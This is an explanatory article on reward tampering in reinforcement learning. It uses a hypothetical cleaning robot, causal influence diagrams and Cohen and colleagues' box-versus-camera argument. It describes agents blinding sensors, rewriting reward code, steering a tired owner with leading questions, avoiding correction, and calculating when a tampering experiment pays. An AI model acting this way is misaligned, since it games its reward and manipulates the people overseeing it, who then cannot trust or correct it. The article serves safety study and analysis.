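# How an Agent's Own Experiments Can Change What Its Reward Signal Measures

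## What a reward signal measures, and what counts as an experiment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns what to do by acting and receiving scores for the results. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera picture, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot which movements to make, so it tries some, and a learning algorithm makes the ones that led to more reward more likely next time.

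The agent aims to maximise total reward over the long run. In a task of ten steps, the total is the sum of ten rewards, and a good agent will accept poor rewards early on to get better ones later. Programs that play Go or control robots learn this way. Language models also learn this way in part. Developers first train them on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to teach them skills such as mathematics and coding.

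All of this assumes that the reward measures what the designers care about. Some device has to take that measurement, and it is usually in the same world as the agent. If the agent can reach the device, it can change what the reward measures, and may do so just by trying things out.

### Why a learning agent has to experiment

An agent that already knew how its environment worked could compute the best plan and follow it. Agents rarely know this, so they have to learn while acting, which creates the exploration–exploitation trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) defines exploitation as choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. Exploration means choosing an action whose reward is uncertain, and possibly worse, to gain information. A cleaning robot that earned a little reward with a dry cloth on its first day, and never explored, would keep using the cloth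 and never learn whether a mop would earn more.

The simplest way to explore is to choose some actions at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives as its example, the agent takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. With epsilon at 0.05, one step in twenty is random. This is called undirected exploration because the random choice ignores what the agent has learned. Directed exploration methods, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), use past experience to steer the agent towards situations that it has seldom visited or that look informative.

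The most deliberate kind of exploration is a planned test, for which the agent needs hypotheses. A probability distribution over hypotheses lists possible accounts of the world and gives each a number for how likely the agent thinks it is, with the numbers adding up to one. Suppose the robot finds a dark mark on the floor and gives probability 0.7 to dirt and 0.3 to wood grain. Scrubbing removes dirt nine times in ten and never removes grain. If the robot scrubs and the mark vanishes, it was dirt. If the mark stays, the probability of dirt falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30), or about 0.19. The robot chose to scrub because the two hypotheses predict different results. A robot acting at random might scrub the same mark and learn the same thing, but it wouldn't have chosen to scrub in order to find out.

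An experiment here is an action taken at least partly to learn from its result, a definition broad enough to cover both robots. The random scrub barely qualifies, because the designers, rather than the robot, added the randomness for the sake of learning.

How an agent explores affects what it is likely to find. If a robot picks at random among four moves, any particular sequence of six comes up about once in 4,096 attempts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the amount of undirected exploration needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of possible states, while some directed methods need an amount that grows only polynomially. A random explorer is therefore likely to find mainly tricks that take a move or two, while an explorer that plans is likely to reach tricks that take many. Directed methods are hard to apply, however, when the observations are as rich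 as camera images.

### A robot, a camera and eight spots of dirt

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it closes its eyes. Suppose that a robot's camera photographs the floor, a program counts the dirt spots in the picture, and the reward at each step is minus the count. The floor has eight spots, so the robot's reward starts at −8 per step. Its owner wants all eight cleaned up.

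The reward channel is everything between the floor and that −8: the camera, the wires, the counting program, and any person whose judgements go into the program. The counting program is the implemented reward function. Amodei and colleagues point out that even the score of a board game must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of action could gain access to it. Textbooks leave out this step and treat the reward as given by the environment.

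Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward from the intended reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward encourages the task the designers had in mind, and here it is minus the number of spots really on the floor. In a simulation, researchers can write down both. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, gave each of their small simulated worlds a visible reward and a hidden "performance function" that scores what the designers want. One of the toy worlds in *MONA* (2025) also has two rewards. An agent that blocks a camera with a box can keep collecting +1 for every box it pushes into a hole, while an ideal reward, which it never receives, subtracts 1 for each box after the first. Outside simulations, no such second function is available.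 Leike and colleagues observe that it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

The robot also has only partial observation, meaning that its observations leave out part of the state of the world. It receives only a picture of the floor. Amodei and colleagues give this as the reason the robot closes its eyes. Nobody has a perfect measure of how clean an office is, so designers end up rewarding the robot based on what it perceives.

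Now let the robot explore. Among the things it might try are these:

- clean a patch of floor and look at it;
- turn the camera to the wall;
- cover the lens with a cloth for one step, then uncover it;
- ask the owner whether the floor is clean.

Cleaning a patch shows whether the mop works, and turning the camera shows how the count depends on where the lens points. Covering the lens with the cloth shows what the program reports when it has no picture of the floor, and the owner can explain what "clean" is supposed to mean. A learner with no other information has no obvious reason to skip any of these.

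### What changes when the count changes

When the robot cleans a patch with one spot in it, the floor goes from eight spots to seven. The count also drops to seven, so the observed and intended rewards both rise to −7. The reading changed because the floor changed, and the signal still measures the same thing as before.

The cloth works differently. The floor keeps its eight spots, the count drops to zero, and the observed reward jumps from −8 to 0 while the intended reward stays at −8. What has changed is the relation between the floor and the reading. A moment ago every spot cost the robot one point, and now spots make no difference at all. Over ten steps the two rewards come far apart. Say that a cleaning step removes one spot, that covering or uncovering the lens takes a step, and that the reward arrives at the end of each step:

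| What the robot does for ten steps | Total observed reward | Total intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans from the first step | −28 | −28 |
| Covers the lens and leaves it covered | 0 | −80 |
| Covers the lens, uncovers it, then cleans | −36 | −44 |

The brief trial in the bottom row does little harm to the floor. It delays the cleaning by two steps, and each step of delay loses eight points. Even in observed reward, the trial earns less over these ten steps than cleaning at once. But the robot has now learned that a covered lens yields 0 at every step, which is better than any amount of cleaning for an agent that maximises observed reward. Taking the cloth off restores the channel, but the robot still knows what it learned.

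A robot with access to its own software could break the same relation by rewriting the counting program instead of using the cloth to change the program's input. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists manipulating the reward function's inputs and rewriting its source code as separate routes, along with a third, influencing the users who train the reward function.

Turning the camera to the wall also brings the count to zero, but it is harder to classify. A robot has to look around in order to work, and Everitt and colleagues accept that the relation between the world and the reading shifts whenever the robot turns its head. They call it tampering only when the agent pushes that relation beyond the range of variation its designers intended. Taping little pictures to the lens does that, but glancing at the wall while crossing the room does not. Leaving the camera pointed at the wall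 all afternoon probably would. Physically, a camera always shows whatever is in front of it, even a cloth or a picture, so Everitt and colleagues define the relation in terms of the features of the world that matter for the task. The boundary then depends on what the designers meant, which they seldom write down, but a purely physical definition would be worse because it would have to treat the glance and the cloth alike.

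Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation could learn to approximate it by asking an easier question, "is the room clean?" Suppose the owner's answers also adjust the counting program. If the robot asks whether two marks under the table count as dirt and the owner says yes, the robot has learned something about a standard the owner already held. Suppose instead that it asks, late in the evening, whether the owner would really mind leaving those two marks. The tired owner says no, and the program stops counting marks under the table. The observed reward is now −6 with eight spots still on the floor, but the intended reward is still −8 by the standard the owner held that morning.

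In the evening version, the owner's standard has changed while the floor and the camera have not, so the signal now measures something else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe interventions of this general sort as "decoupling the reward from its intended referent". The phrase fits both the cloth and the leading question. The leading question is harder to detect because owners also change their minds for good reasons, and a program that follows those changes is working as designed. The robot can take the cloth off again, but it may have no way to restore the opinion the owner held that morning.

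### Tampering and gaming

Tampering means influencing the reward channel so that the observed reward no longer tracks the intended reward as designed. An agent can also earn undeserved reward without tampering. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make new messes to clean. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a robot rewarded for little visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. In both cases the sensors and the program work as built, but the designers wrote a rule that rewards the wrong thing.

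*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming and distinguishes it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a small example of how easily gaming can arise. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Under the true reward, cleaning the attic alone is worth 1 and cleaning the other two rooms is worth 2. Under the simplified reward that the robot receives, the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms together are worth 0. The robot therefore cleans the attic, even if its reward sensor is flawless.

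Gaming and tampering are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward function, whereas tampering bypasses or changes that function. This clearly holds for a robot that rewrites its counting program, since a better program is no help once the robot has replaced it. It holds less clearly for the cloth over the lens, because a program that recognised a black picture as no reading, and gave no reward for it, would remove the incentive to cover the lens. Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with the inputs as a special variety of gaming, in which the agent feeds false information to the implemented reward function. Covering the lens therefore fits both categories, and the common label "reward hacking" does not distinguish between them.

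One also cannot tell the two apart from the rewards alone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, describes all such failures with a corruption function, which takes the true reward in each state and returns the observed one. In an ordinary state, it returns the true reward unchanged. In one imagined example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the function returns the maximum reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. The paper describes a real agent in a boat-racing game in the same way. That agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Its reward channel was intact, unlike the robot's, yet both cases show high observed reward and a true reward of zero. To call one of them tampering, one has to know which parts of the world make up the reward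 channel and what the designers assumed about them.

### Accidental and deliberate changes

The robot in the shower did not go there to break its sensor. Everitt and colleagues list this case separately from that of an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel and gives itself maximum reward. The damage to the measurement may still be the same in both cases.

An agent can learn to tamper with its reward signal without planning to. Suppose the cleaning robot, on one of its random steps, flings a cloth that lands on its camera lens. The count drops to zero, and the learning algorithm makes the fling a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot routinely covers its lens, without ever having needed a concept of a camera or a reward. Everitt and colleagues (2021) leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and they remark that competence often comes before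 comprehension.

An agent that can predict the effect of a cloth on a camera doesn't have to cover the lens by accident first. It can fetch the cloth deliberately, either because it expects a higher reading or because it is unsure what the reading will be and wants to find out. Keeping the cloths in another room would protect the lens well enough from a robot that explores at random, but much less from one that plans.

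## How causal diagrams separate testing the world from altering the measurement

A robot may cover its lens with a cloth to get a higher reading or to find out what the reading will be. The movement is the same in both cases, but a causal influence diagram can help separate the two motives. The diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, the events around it and its rewards, with arrows showing what can affect what. Each motive corresponds to a different path through the graph.

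### Nodes, arrows and information links

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, usually drawn as a square. The person's fitness is a utility node, the quantity the program tries to maximize. Everything else is a chance node, including the person's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker. Physical activity has one arrow to the step count and another to fitness, because moving more can make the person fitter.

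Unlike other arrows, those into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent knows when it decides. The program receives the step count but has no direct measure of activity, so there is an arrow to the recommendation from the step count but not from activity. The arrows may not form a loop, so if a decision changes something that later affects another decision, the diagram needs a separate node for each moment.

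The graph contains no numbers. To calculate anything, one must also specify how likely each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Decision nodes are the exception, because the agent sets them by choosing a policy, a rule that turns the information it receives through the information links into an action. An optimal policy has the highest expected total utility.

For the cleaning robot, let A_1 be its first action, S_2 the state of the floor afterwards and R_2 the reward that follows. Arrows run from A_1 to S_2 and from S_2 to R_2. The floor at the next step, S_3, depends on both S_2 and the next action, A_2, so A_1 can also affect the later reward R_3.

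Suppose the robot doesn't know how well its mop works. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty with an extra chance node that has arrows into the states but no information link to any action. Later actions may depend on every earlier state, action and reward, since these are evidence about the hidden node. In an experiment, the robot mops at A_1, the hidden quality of the mop helps determine the state of the floor at S_2, and the robot takes what it sees into account when it chooses A_2.

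### The path rule

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Causes work only in the direction of the arrows, so an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a node only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from one of its decisions through that node to a reward.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues apply the rule to Mr Jones, who wants green grass and reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to run his sprinkler. He would gain from controlling the weather because it affects the grass, but he can't, since no arrow leads from the sprinkler to the weather. A path does lead from his decision to the grass, so he waters it.

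*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines when an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a node X. The definition compares the agent's expected utility under an optimal policy in two cases. In the actual case, everything responds to the action the agent took. In the hypothetical case, X alone responds as though the agent had chosen some other action, while everything else still responds to the actual one. The agent has the incentive if expected utility differs between the two cases for every optimal policy.

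The cleaning robot's lens fits the definition. An optimal maximiser of observed reward covers the lens and gets 0. If the lens were uncovered, as it would be had the robot picked up the mop, but the floor stayed the same, the program would detect the eight spots and the reward would be −8. The robot's reward therefore depends on what it does to the lens.

The paper then proves that a diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Here "admits" means that at least one choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive, though other choices may not.

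The calorie paper of 2019 used a broader idea, the intervention incentive, which exists whenever the agent would benefit if someone gave it control of the node. By that test, Mr Jones has an incentive to change the weather. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) narrowed the idea by considering only the ways the agent's own decision can affect the node. Researchers still use this narrower test, and *MONA* proves with it that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every state and reward from the present step to the end of the task, whereas a learner trained on MONA's short-sighted objective has one only over those of the present step. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering and recommenders that polarise their users' politics among the safety problems that researchers have modelled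 with this family of diagrams.

### When actions can change the reward rule

A textbook diagram leaves the reward function out, because nothing in the environment can alter it. Everitt and colleagues put it in. They write the reward at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ^R_t, the reward parameter, stands for whatever determines the implemented reward function at that moment. It could be a line of code or a set of learned weights. The intended reward follows the same formula with a fixed parameter that expresses what the user wants. The implemented parameter can change between steps, and its next value depends on its present value, on what the user wants, on the state and on the agent's action. The model therefore covers both a user who corrects the program and an agent that interferes with it.

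An action can now affect the reward along two kinds of path. Along A_1 → S_2 → R_2, the robot changes the floor and the program scores the result. Along A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2, the robot changes the program itself. The user benefits from clean floors and rarely from the value of a parameter, so the designers want the robot to earn its reward by changing the state.

A small simulated world shows the difference. The agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

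R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with them reversed. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both. Two other tiles represent the parameters, and each time the agent steps on one, that parameter flips between −1 and +1.

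Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Once the agent has finished pushing, its rewards per step are these:

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user, brings both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Walks around the user, flips the diamond parameter, brings everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

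An optimal maximiser of observed reward chooses the bottom row, making both parameters positive and then collecting everything it can push. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes an earlier version of this world in which the agent pushes words around the grid to change the rules, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Rocks outnumber diamonds there, so the agent gets the most reward by making rocks the rewarded object and then gathering them.

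The middle row of the table is also tampering, although the agent in it never touches a parameter. The designers relied on the agent neither visiting the parameter tiles nor walking around the user. By avoiding the user, the agent keeps a faulty reward function that it would otherwise have lost. Everitt and colleagues accept that this detour, an ordinary movement in itself, counts as tampering only because of what the user's tile represents and what the designers relied on.

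### When actions can change the view

The cloth over the lens leaves the counting program alone and changes what it receives. For this the same paper uses a second parameter:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

Here O_t is the observation, such as a camera picture, and Θ^O_t describes how the task-relevant features of the world show up in it. For the cleaning robot, Θ^O has one value when the lens is clear and another when a cloth covers it. The reward function depends on the state only through current and past observations. The important path is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, in which the robot acts on the lens, which changes the picture and therefore the reward.

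In the grid built to illustrate this, the agent sees only a block of four tiles to its upper right. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the picture of a visible tile, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a lens. The view can hold four fakes, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

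An agent that optimally maximises observed reward keeps returning to the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles seem to hold diamonds. It then walks to the goal area. If the goal area fills its view, it collects a reward of 4 per step, even though there are no diamonds there. It would have collected only 1 per step by pushing the grid's one real diamond into the goal area.

Each model has a parameter that actions can affect, but in practice the view, which is the relation between world and picture, is harder to check than the reward function. A reward function is a program with definite inputs, so its designers can test it on as many pictures as they like. Testing the view in the same way would require setting the state of the world at will to see what the camera returns, which nobody can do. Both kinds of tampering still come up in new work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child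 Proposal* (2026), which studies neural networks that learn to care for a recipient in a small finite world, includes a falsified report and a hidden observation as two cases of input tampering.

Blinding a sensor also handicaps the agent if it needs that sensor itself. A cleaning robot with a cloth over its only camera can't find its charger. In the diagram, this drawback appears as a path from the picture through the robot's next action to a later reward. It gives the robot a reason not to cover the lens, though the reason may be weak if the robot can collect 0 per step without moving. Giving the counting program its own camera on the ceiling removes the drawback, because the robot can then blind the program and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate sensors strengthen the net incentive to tamper. A ceiling camera may be harder to reach, but that protects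 the measurement only as long as the robot can't reach it.

### Controlling a node and making it more informative

The program that recommends calories could benefit from influencing either the person's exercise or the fitness tracker's firmware. Getting the person to exercise more would raise fitness directly. Upgrading the firmware would make the step count more accurate, which would improve fitness only by helping the program make better recommendations. Everitt and colleagues call the first a direct incentive, or an incentive for control, and the second an indirect incentive, or an incentive for information.

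A causal diagram shows whether an agent could have an incentive to control a node or only to make it more informative. If some directed path from the node to a reward avoids the agent's later actions, the agent may have an incentive to control the node. If every path runs through one of those actions, then according to the reward-tampering paper, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the node is to make it more informative about something else. In that case the node can affect the reward only by changing what the agent does, so the agent can gain from a more accurate reading but not from acting on one it has falsified.

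For example, a robot has time to scrub one half of a floor, and the dirt is equally likely to be on the left or the right half. An inspector whom the robot cannot influence gives it a reward of 1 for scrubbing the dirty half and 0 otherwise. The robot's lens is smeared, so its picture shows the correct half only 70% of the time, and the robot expects a reward of 0.7. Wiping the lens would make the picture correct 95% of the time and raise the expected reward to 0.95, so the robot has a motive to clean it. If the robot instead taped a picture of dirt over the left side of the lens, the camera would always indicate the left half. The expected reward would fall to 0.5, which gives the robot a motive not to rig the lens.

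Suppose the inspector is replaced by a program that checks the robot's picture after the scrubbing and gives a reward of 1 if it shows no dirt. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the whole lens then earns 1 every time. The robot, the lens and the dirt are the same as before, but the diagram now has an arrow from the picture to the reward. This arrow completes a path from the lens to the reward that does not pass through the robot's choice of which half to scrub.

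An information motive needs something to be informative about. Mr Jones would like a more accurate weather forecast, but he has no use for a more punctual newspaper, because the arrival of the newspaper reveals nothing about the weather that he doesn't already get from the forecast. The formal test for this is d-separation, which determines whether information can pass between two nodes once the agent knows certain others. It follows paths in either direction along the arrows, because wet ground is evidence of rain just as rain is a cause of wet ground. Three patterns decide whether a path is open:

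- In a chain, where activity affects the step count and the step count feeds an estimate of walking distance, knowing the middle node blocks the path. The estimate adds nothing once the program has the step count.
- In a fork, where activity affects both fitness and the step count, the step count is evidence about fitness until the program knows the activity itself.
- In a collider, where a burglar and an earthquake can both set off an alarm, the two causes are unrelated until someone hears the alarm. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

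An unobserved node can be worth observing only if an open path connects it to a reward that the agent's decision can affect. For the robot with the inspector, the dirt's location meets this condition, and a clear lens is valuable because it shows where the dirt is.

The path rule excludes a motive to bias the information an agent gathers, but the agent may still use unpleasant means to get it. A robot that wants to know what its owner means by "clean" might wake the owner at night or keep asking until it gets an answer. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences.

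### The four experiments of the cleaning robot

The cleaning robot might mop a patch and look at it, turn its camera to the wall, cover the lens for one step, or ask the owner whether the floor is clean. The robot's diagram represents all these options with a single decision node, so to examine one experiment, we have to trace which arrows carry that action's effects.

Mopping affects the reward along the path the designers intended, from action to floor to picture to reward. The robot also sees how much dirt is gone and learns how well the mop works, so it has both a control motive and an information motive for mopping. Neither motive gives it a reason to alter the lens or the program.

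Turning the camera changes the picture, which affects both the robot's next decision and its reward. The robot may be looking for dirt elsewhere in the room, or it may prefer to face the wall because the wall has no spots. The diagram has the same arrows whether the robot takes a quick glance or spends an afternoon facing the wall, so it can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires knowing the range of camera movement the designers had in mind.

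The diagram for the cloth has the same arrows as the one for the camera movement. A control motive is also possible here, because the path from lens to picture to reward does not pass through the robot's later actions. But the brief trial is a poor way to satisfy that motive, since over ten steps it earns −36 even if the covered lens returns 0, while cleaning from the start earns −28. A robot that wanted only immediate control would leave the cloth on.

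The trial makes sense if the robot is unsure what the program does with a black picture. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.6 to a reading of 0 and probability 0.4 to a fault penalty of −20 per step. Leaving the cloth on for all ten steps regardless of the reward has an expected total of 0.4 × (−200) = −80. A more careful plan is to cover the lens for one step and keep the cloth on only if the reward is 0. If the penalty appears, the robot loses 20 in that step, 8 in the next step as it uncovers the lens, and 28 over the other eight steps as it cleans, for a total of −56. The careful plan therefore has an expected total of 0.4 × (−56) = −22.4, which beats cleaning from the start by 5.6 points. If the robot couldn't see the first reward before acting again, its best plan would be to clean.

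So the trial with the cloth can be a true experiment, carried out for information, but that information is useful only because the robot could then keep its lens covered. If the inspector set the reward instead of the counting program, the program's response to a black picture would not affect the reward, and a robot that cared only about reward would have no reason to use a step finding out what it was. An agent's curiosity about its reward channel can thus depend on having a way to exploit that channel.

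Of the four experiments, asking the owner is the only one that designers can make purely a way to gain information by changing what the question and answer can affect. Suppose the owner's standard determines the reward, the question cannot change that standard, and the answer goes only to the robot. Every path from the answer to the reward then runs through the robot's later actions. The robot does best with an answer that reflects the standard accurately, so it should ask while the owner is awake and can see the marks in question, and it should avoid leading questions, which would only mislead it.

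If the answer also adjusts the counting program, a second path runs from question to answer to program to reward. Along that path, the agent gets more reward from a tired owner's "yes, it's clean" than from a rested owner's "no". Cutting the link between the answer and the program would close this path. Even with that link cut, the question can still affect the reward if it can change the owner's standard and the reward depends on the owner's current standard.

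Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, find this last kind of path wherever people provide the reward. A person has to see what a system did before judging it, and what the person sees can sway the judgement. The system therefore has an incentive to manipulate the person even in a single exchange, and longer exchanges strengthen that incentive. It remains even if the person has an AI adviser that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. The adviser may make the person harder to fool, but the person is still on the path between behaviour and reward, and the system also gains an incentive to fool the adviser.

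### What the arrows leave undecided

An arrow means that one node can affect another, but it doesn't show whether it will, or whether the effect is positive or negative. If the counting program gives −20 for every black picture, the path from lens to reward is still there, but covering the lens is a mistake. If a reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it, although the arrow from the action to the reward parameter remains. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent. Where they find a path, they say that the agent "may" have the goal.

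Proving that an agent gains more reward by tampering requires knowing something about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent an action that rewires its reward, so that every later reward has the same high value. The paper assumes that even half this value exceeds any legitimate reward, and it follows that rewiring yields more reward than any honest course of action. The proof is sound, but it depends almost entirely on that assumption. A causal diagram doesn't represent the size of rewards, so it can't show that tampering yields more reward or that one incentive is stronger than another.

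Nearly any useful agent also has control incentives over something. A cleaning robot, for example, needs a path from its actions to the floor in order to clean. Designers therefore have to check particular nodes, such as the lens or the owner's opinions, rather than rule out all paths.

A causal diagram can be used to show that an agent lacks a motive only if it includes every arrow that exists. *Agent Incentives* points out that designers often know the arrows because they built the system. But they can miss some. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of ordinary moves exploits a bug and runs arbitrary code. Someone drawing a diagram of the game would be unlikely to include an arrow from the jump button to the program that keeps score. Causal relations that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram, which is a problem when a robot keeps discovering new things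 it can do.

Even when the diagram is complete, an agent with no motive to alter the measurement channel may still alter it. *Agent Incentives* excludes side effects from its definition of a control incentive. A robot rewarded by the inspector might splash the inspector's lens every time it mops because that is the fastest way to mop, and it would have no control incentive on the lens. A robot exploring with random actions can also throw a cloth over a sensor without any motive. The path rule covers only the changes a reward maximiser could use as a means, so it can miss other changes the agent might cause.

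The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision, but a learning agent makes thousands. One remedy, according to Everitt and colleagues, is to treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, but then an incentive can't be traced to a particular step. Another is to hold all the other decisions fixed, which is unrealistic if the agent would adapt them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the test for valuable information to agents that make several decisions. Systems with more than one agent are even harder to analyze. In a common design, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting future reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so under the single-decision test the actor has no control incentive on the world. It still behaves as if it were trying to control the world, because the critic keeps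 learning which actions lead to reward.

Training may also produce an agent that doesn't pursue the objective in the diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study a program that answers questions about the weather from temperature, rainfall and wind measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward, but the developers still want the program to report its honest best guess about sunshine. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest program, even if all the feedback is correct. The program may instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept as true, which can earn the same score in training as honesty.

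The cleaning robot's designers face a similar ambiguity. As long as the lens stays clear and the camera points at the floor, a robot whose goal is fewer spots on the floor receives the same rewards for the same work as one whose goal is fewer spots in the picture.

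## Why an agent may need to tamper with its reward to learn what the reward means

The cleaning robot can be as unsure about what its reward depends on as its designers are about its goal. It has received rewards of −8, −7 and then −6, and each matched both the floor and the camera's picture of it. Unless the robot already knows how its reward channel works, it can't tell from those rewards which of the two they depend on. Further cleaning won't help, because it changes the floor and the picture together. The robot could find out in one step by taping a false picture over the lens, which would change what the camera sees but not the floor.

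Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run this kind of experiment, conclude that its reward depends on the signal, and then try to control the signal permanently. Their argument rests on several assumptions, and the most influential objection is that training may not produce an agent that wants reward.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, reporting without error how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched the number on the box, but they have also always matched the number the camera saw. It therefore has two hypotheses about where reward comes from:

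- Under the box hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box.
- Under the camera hypothesis, reward equals the number the camera sees.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is far from the agent's own computations and the camera is close to them. Other hypotheses equate reward with something even closer, such as the number that travels down the wire from the camera.

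An agent that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each one by the probability that it gave to the data:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

As long as the box and the camera agree, the two hypotheses give the same probability to every reward, so observing rewards doesn't change the ratio between the hypotheses' probabilities. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.1 for the camera hypothesis and 0.9 for the box hypothesis will still have those probabilities after a million steps without tampering.

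To tell the two hypotheses apart, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The reward is 1, because the camera supplies it. Even if, under the box hypothesis, a glitch had a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a reward of 1, the probability of the camera hypothesis would rise from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.92.

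The test can refute the box hypothesis, but no test can show that reward depends on the world directly, because every reward reaches the agent through some physical channel. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to separate the message from its referent, the thing the message is about. The agent could refute the camera hypothesis by interfering further along the channel, for instance with the wire, but only in favour of a hypothesis that reward depends on something even closer to its own machinery.

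The agent in this example is right that its observed reward follows the camera, and the designers chose a good thing to measure, since the box is perfect by assumption. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this is why he dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that the designers could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

### What a test is worth

Whether the agent should run the test depends on what it could do with the result. In an invented example, an agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. Its honest work keeps the box at 0.6, so it gets a reward of 0.6 per step out of a possible 1, and it has 100 steps left. It can use one of them to hold up the paper marked 1.

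If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and earn an extra 0.4 in each of the 100 steps. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 points. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent takes the paper down and goes back to work, having lost at most one step's reward of 0.6. The expected loss is at most 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 points. The test therefore has an expected net gain of about 3.5 points, even though the agent thinks it will probably gain nothing. If the agent can tape the paper up and keep working, it loses even less.

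Changing one number at a time can reverse the verdict:

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.00 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Probability of the camera hypothesis is 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | No |
| Only 10 steps remain | 0.40 | 0.54 | No |
| The test needs 6 steps of preparation without reward | 3.76 | 4.14 | No |
| Honest work already earns 0.95 per step | 0.50 | 0.86 | No |
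| Probability is 0.01, but 1,000 steps remain | 4.00 | 0.59 | Yes |

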